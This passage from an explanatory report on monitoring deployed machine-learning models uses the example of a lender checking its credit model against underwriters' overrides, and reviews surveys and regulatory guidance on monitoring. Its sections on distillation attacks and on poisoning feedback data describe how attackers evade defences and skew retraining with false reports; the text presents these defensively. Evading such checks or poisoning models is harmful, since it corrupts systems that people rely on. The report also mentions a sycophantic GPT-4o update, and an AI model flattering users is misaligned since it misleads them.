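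Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers obtain by around 90–99%. This estimate is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of the copying it fails to detect. The published cases include only campaigns that a company noticed, so they cannot show what share went undetected. The companies also have a commercial interest in portraying competitors as copiers, although several of them and the US government describe similar activity.

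The companies' own accounts also suggest that copiers adapt. OpenAI told a US House committee in a February 2026 memo that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). According to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and used intermediaries to hide where the requests came from (Just Security). In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) judged that leading AI companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse in general had met with "mixed success". Stricter controls also make the products harder for legitimate customers to use.

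### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Gmail users can override its spam filter by marking a message as "not spam", and Google trains the filter on these reports, so spammers have a reason to submit false ones. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Some of the most advanced spammer groups reported massive amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping to change what the filter treats as spam.

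Taking the override rate at face value would have been a serious mistake in this case. A surge of "not spam" reports normally suggests that the filter is blocking too many good messages, and the obvious remedy is to make it more lenient, which is what the spammers wanted. Gmail users who report messages can be attackers or victims, so Google has to judge who is reporting as well as what they report.

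Attackers can also use false feedback to harm someone else. Bursztein mentions a group of users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. An analyst who took the ratings at face value would have concluded that the app had suddenly got worse. Bursztein therefore advises checking that feedback is authentic before letting it trigger a penalty.

An attacker can poison a model without controlling much of its training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that attackers who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A targeted attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. SpamBayes is an old and simple filter, so the 1% figure doesn't apply to current models. But the 2008 result shows that poisoning too little data to trigger a drift test can still do serious damage. At the lender,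 changing 1% of 10,000 cases would move the KS statistic by at most 0.01, about half the threshold.

### When a model learns from overrides

An attacker has the same opportunity at the lender if the model is retrained on overrides. Even honest overrides are poor labels, since only 24% of them correct an error. Suppose the lender still retrains its model to imitate its underwriters' decisions, and a dishonest underwriter works with a loan broker. Each week she approves 50 of the broker's clients whom the model recommended declining.

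These approvals are only 0.5% of the week's decisions, and they raise the override rate from 12.5% to 13%, which is within the control limits. But underwriters normally approve only 176 applicants a week against the model's advice, so the 50 false approvals make up 22% of the cases from which the model could learn that its refusals were too strict. All 50 push the model toward approving the broker's clients. If the attack succeeds and the retrained model begins to recommend approving them, the underwriter no longer has to override it, and the override rate falls back to 12.5%.

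Bursztein recommends several defences that the lender could adapt, such as limiting how many training examples any one person contributes. The lender's 20 underwriters each approve about nine applicants a week against the model's advice. If the lender used at most 15 such cases a week from any underwriter, the dishonest one would supply about 8% of the cases used. Limits are less effective for a public product, because one attacker can control many accounts. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped create an active black market in both.

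Instead of a strict limit, the lender could give each additional example from the same person less weight. It could also weight underwriters by how often audits have shown their overrides to be right. Angelova and colleagues found that past skill was a reasonable guide to later skill among the bail judges they studied, which suggests such weights could work. The lender must choose the audited cases at random, or an underwriter could earn a high weight on easy cases.

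Before releasing a retrained model, the lender should run it alongside the old one on the same applications and list the recommendations that differ. If 60 refusals have become approvals and 50 of those applicants came through one broker, the problem is obvious. It might not show up in an average accuracy score, because 50 changed recommendations are only 0.5% of the total.

The new model should also pass a test on what Bursztein calls a golden dataset, a curated collection of normal cases and known attacks. The lender must keep these cases out of training and take their labels from audits or repayment records. If the lender also used overrides to label the test cases, an attacker could corrupt both the model and the test. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, although no attacker was involved.

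These checks are needed at every update. The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners calls for retesting a model each time it takes in user feedback, and for protecting that feedback as carefully as the original training data. A lender does not meet this standard if it secures its loan records but trains its next model on any underwriter's feedback without similar protection.

### Telling drift from poisoning

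The same guidance treats data drift and malicious modification as separate risks. It suggests that a slow change in a system's performance is more likely to come from drift, and an abrupt, dramatic change from an attack. The reasoning is that attackers often want a large effect quickly, whereas populations and habits usually change over months or years.

Abruptness is a weak test for an attack, even as a rule of thumb. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every value at once. The Equifax fault and the arrival of COVID-19 were also abrupt, and neither was an attack on a model. If software faults, new rules and advertising campaigns caused ten abrupt changes a year at the lender, and an attack caused one, only one abrupt change in eleven would be hostile. A patient attacker could also cause a gradual change that looks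 like ordinary drift.

The rule also relies mainly on monitoring the model's accuracy, which the lender must wait a year to measure. Until then, the lender can apply the rule only to inputs, outputs and overrides.

The lender can learn more from which cases changed. If a feed switches to kilometres, every record from that feed changes by the same factor, whoever submitted it, and the change probably coincides with a software release. Hostile applications are more likely to share a broker, a bank account or a device, while other applications stay the same. To tell the two apart, the lender needs to know where each record came from and what happened to it before it reached the model. The guidance recommends keeping this history in a log that people can add to but not edit, so that an attacker cannot erase the evidence.

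## Surveys of practice and official guidance

Authorities recommend many practices, such as keeping a log that nobody can edit. Researchers mostly have to ask organisations what they do in practice, and respondents may not know or admit how little monitoring takes place.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues gathered such views for NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026. They held three workshops in spring 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The problems mentioned earlier include missing labels, underused telemetry (the data that software records automatically about its use) and feedback that comes mainly from unhappy users.

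Such feedback exaggerates the error rate but can still show a trend. Suppose 5% of the lender's 10,000 weekly chatbot answers are wrong, and borrowers respond to a survey after 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. The lender gets 100 responses about wrong answers and 190 about right ones, so 34% of the responses concern errors. If the error rate doubles, that share rises to 53%. The rise is evidence of more errors only if the two response rates have not changed.

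On drift, participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and how responding to alarms affects later monitoring. For example, if the lender retrains its model after every drift alarm and uses the latest applications as the new reference data, the drift score will fall even if the new model is no better.

Participants also questioned whether organisations had set performance baselines before they began monitoring, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review. Some did not know what their organisation planned to do when it found an anomaly. The lender has a threshold of 600 wrong recommendations a week, but it also needs to decide who will order an audit and who can suspend the model if an early signal suggests that errors have exceeded that threshold.

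The report is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. Rao and colleagues worked from notes, not recordings, and did not count how many organisations had each problem. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as working for organisations that deploy or distribute AI. Some chose more than one role. The report focuses on generative AI, so it may understate what banks have learned from decades of credit scoring.

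### How many organisations monitor their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after putting them into use, and 58% had done so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know", although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer.

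The question combined evaluation with monitoring, so a hospital that checked a model once after launch could answer yes. The survey had no questions about drift or overrides. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, states that most hospitals that monitored their models lacked continuous drift detection, but the survey results cannot confirm this claim.

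Three-quarters of the hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating their models. Shared accountability may provide useful checks, or each group may expect another to act. An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, found that participants commonly had problems with drift, including a model that worked well for one group and failed for others. At the lender, a data team might receive the drift alarms while an underwriting manager receives the override reports, so neither would see that alarms and overrides had both risen in the same week.

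Surveys of people who build machine learning systems come closer to measuring the two signals. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 188 practitioners from 25 countries in early 2022. Among those who answered the question, 63% said their projects monitored inputs and outputs, and 62% said they monitored outputs and decisions. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), which appears to use the same survey, puts the average share of deployed models with any monitoring at just under 39%.

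These figures do not measure how many teams test for drift or count overrides. A team can record inputs without comparing them with reference data. "Decisions" could mean the model's decisions or its users' decisions, and a team needs a record of both to calculate an override rate.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners and found that 77% monitored their systems. Of all respondents, 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored manually, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these approaches. The 77% is consistent with the earlier 39%, because a practitioner counts as monitoring even if most of the models at their company are not monitored.

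| Survey | What it counts | Share monitored | Nearest figure for drift | Nearest figure for overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimelewicz and colleagues, answers from 2022 | Practitioners and their projects | Under 39% of deployed models, from *Naming the Pain* | 63% monitor inputs and outputs | 62% monitor outputs and decisions |
| Chang and colleagues, answers from 2024 | Hospitals that use predictive AI | 79% for at least a few models | None | None |
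| Naveed and colleagues, published in 2025 | Practitioners | 77% of respondents | None | 9% rely on user feedback |

The 9% may understate the importance of user feedback. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), 19 participants relied on it to find problems in production, and they mentioned it more often than any other method. The survey by Naveed and colleagues seems to have counted each person under one main method, so its figure for user feedback would leave out teams that run automated checks but still learn of many faults from complaints.

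About three-quarters of the practitioners who monitored their systems had encountered problems in use, compared with a little under half of those who did not monitor them. Monitoring may reveal problems that teams without it miss, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

Most respondents said they could find and fix a problem within two days, which is surprisingly fast given how long many labels take to arrive. However, 39% of the problems they described were slow responses or infrastructure failures, which software can detect without labels. The estimates also exclude errors that nobody has noticed yet.

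Similarly, only 8% of the monitoring difficulties in the survey concerned data quality or availability, including missing labels. Extra work, such as handling false alarms, accounted for 40%, and setting up monitors, including choosing alert thresholds, for 31%. NIST's participants emphasized labels more. Only about 30 people answered this question, and a team that has never tried to measure its model's error rate may not know that it lacks the labels to do so.

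### US bank guidance before and after April 2026

In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance that made the analysis of overrides part of ongoing model monitoring. The version that the FDIC adopted in 2017 told banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them, and track how they perform. It also advised banks to treat a high override rate as a warning sign.

The regulators also described overrides in general as a sign that a model had limitations or was not performing as intended. That description is too strong for the lender, since 950 of its 1,250 weekly overrides reject correct recommendations. The regulators did not define a high override rate either, and a cut-off suited to hospital alerts would be useless for the lender's model.

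Tracking how overrides perform is sounder advice, but a lender can do this only for the loans it makes. As another safeguard, the 2011 guidance advised banks to seek criticism from people outside the business line that uses the model, because users tend to focus on the aspects that affect their own pay or results. An independent audit of accepted and overridden recommendations would serve this purpose.

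The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text no longer mentions overrides but keeps ongoing monitoring, including for changes in clients, market conditions and the relevance of data, which would cover much data drift. It also keeps the advice that feedback from users can improve a model. A bank could follow that advice without calculating an override rate, for example by meeting its underwriters twice a year.

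The agencies attribute the revision to their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but give no specific reason for dropping the passage. Banks can still analyse overrides, but they have more freedom not to, since the agencies state that failing to follow the new guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

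The new guidance also applies to fewer banks and models. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's earlier version generally exempted only those with less than $1 billion. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and quickly changing. It could therefore cover the lender's credit model but not the chatbot that answers borrowers' questions. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under their general risk management.

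With *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

### Permitting overrides and counting them

The right to override in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The provider must design the system to make overrides possible. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's operation, and alert the provider and the authorities if the system may pose a risk. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that the provider's customers may supply.

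None of these articles explicitly requires anyone to calculate an override rate. A lender could let its underwriters override individual decisions but discard the record of those overrides, leaving it unable to see patterns across thousands of decisions. The Act also requires high-risk systems to automatically log events relevant to risks and monitoring, but its general logging rule does not name overrides among those events. A provider could decide to include them in its monitoring plan.

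Article 26 sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs, although other laws can require longer. If the lender deletes its logs after six months but waits a year for repayment labels, it will no longer know when the labels arrive which of those loans its underwriters approved against the model's advice.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

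The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It asked about performance measures, data sources, the events that should trigger a closer review, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time. The answers could inform later rules, but the request does not oblige hospitals or manufacturers to monitor anything. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the FDA and European authorities stress that monitoring is important but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

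| Document | Permitting overrides | Counting or analysing overrides | Monitoring for changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Assumes that users will override models | Told banks to analyse them | Yes | Replaced in April 2026 |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Not enforceable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Not explicitly required | Yes, in general terms | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
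| FDA request, 2025 | No duty | No duty | Asks how to do it | Request for comment |

Even requiring lenders to count overrides would not guarantee useful data. The Riyadh hospitals logged overrides, but their logs were mostly uninformative. A regulator that wanted lenders to learn from overrides would also have to ask for audits of accepted recommendations.

### Evidence that the recommended monitoring works

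A survey can show that many teams use a monitoring method, and a regulator can require it, even if nobody has tested whether it finds errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on existing data or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live use.

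Most of the sources without an evaluation were websites for monitoring tools. One company claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, which is evidence that it is popular but not of how many faults it finds or false alarms it raises. The evaluations mostly measured technical results such as accuracy and speed. Few measured whether monitoring helped staff or improved business results.

The review also found that the available methods tend to monitor what is easy to observe. Changes in input features were among the most common targets, but only two of the 94 sources covered concept drift. Human feedback also received limited attention as a data source. A lender that bought a typical tool might therefore get good charts of its applicants' incomes but little help interpreting its underwriters' overrides.

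Comparing organisations that monitor their models with those that don't would not be enough to show whether monitoring works. In the hospital survey, 62% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems evaluated or monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. If the first group had fewer AI failures, the reason could be better staffing or better models rather than monitoring. A hospital group could run a fairer test by introducing drift alarms and override reviews at randomly chosen sites first, while independent reviewers checked a random sample of outputs at every site.
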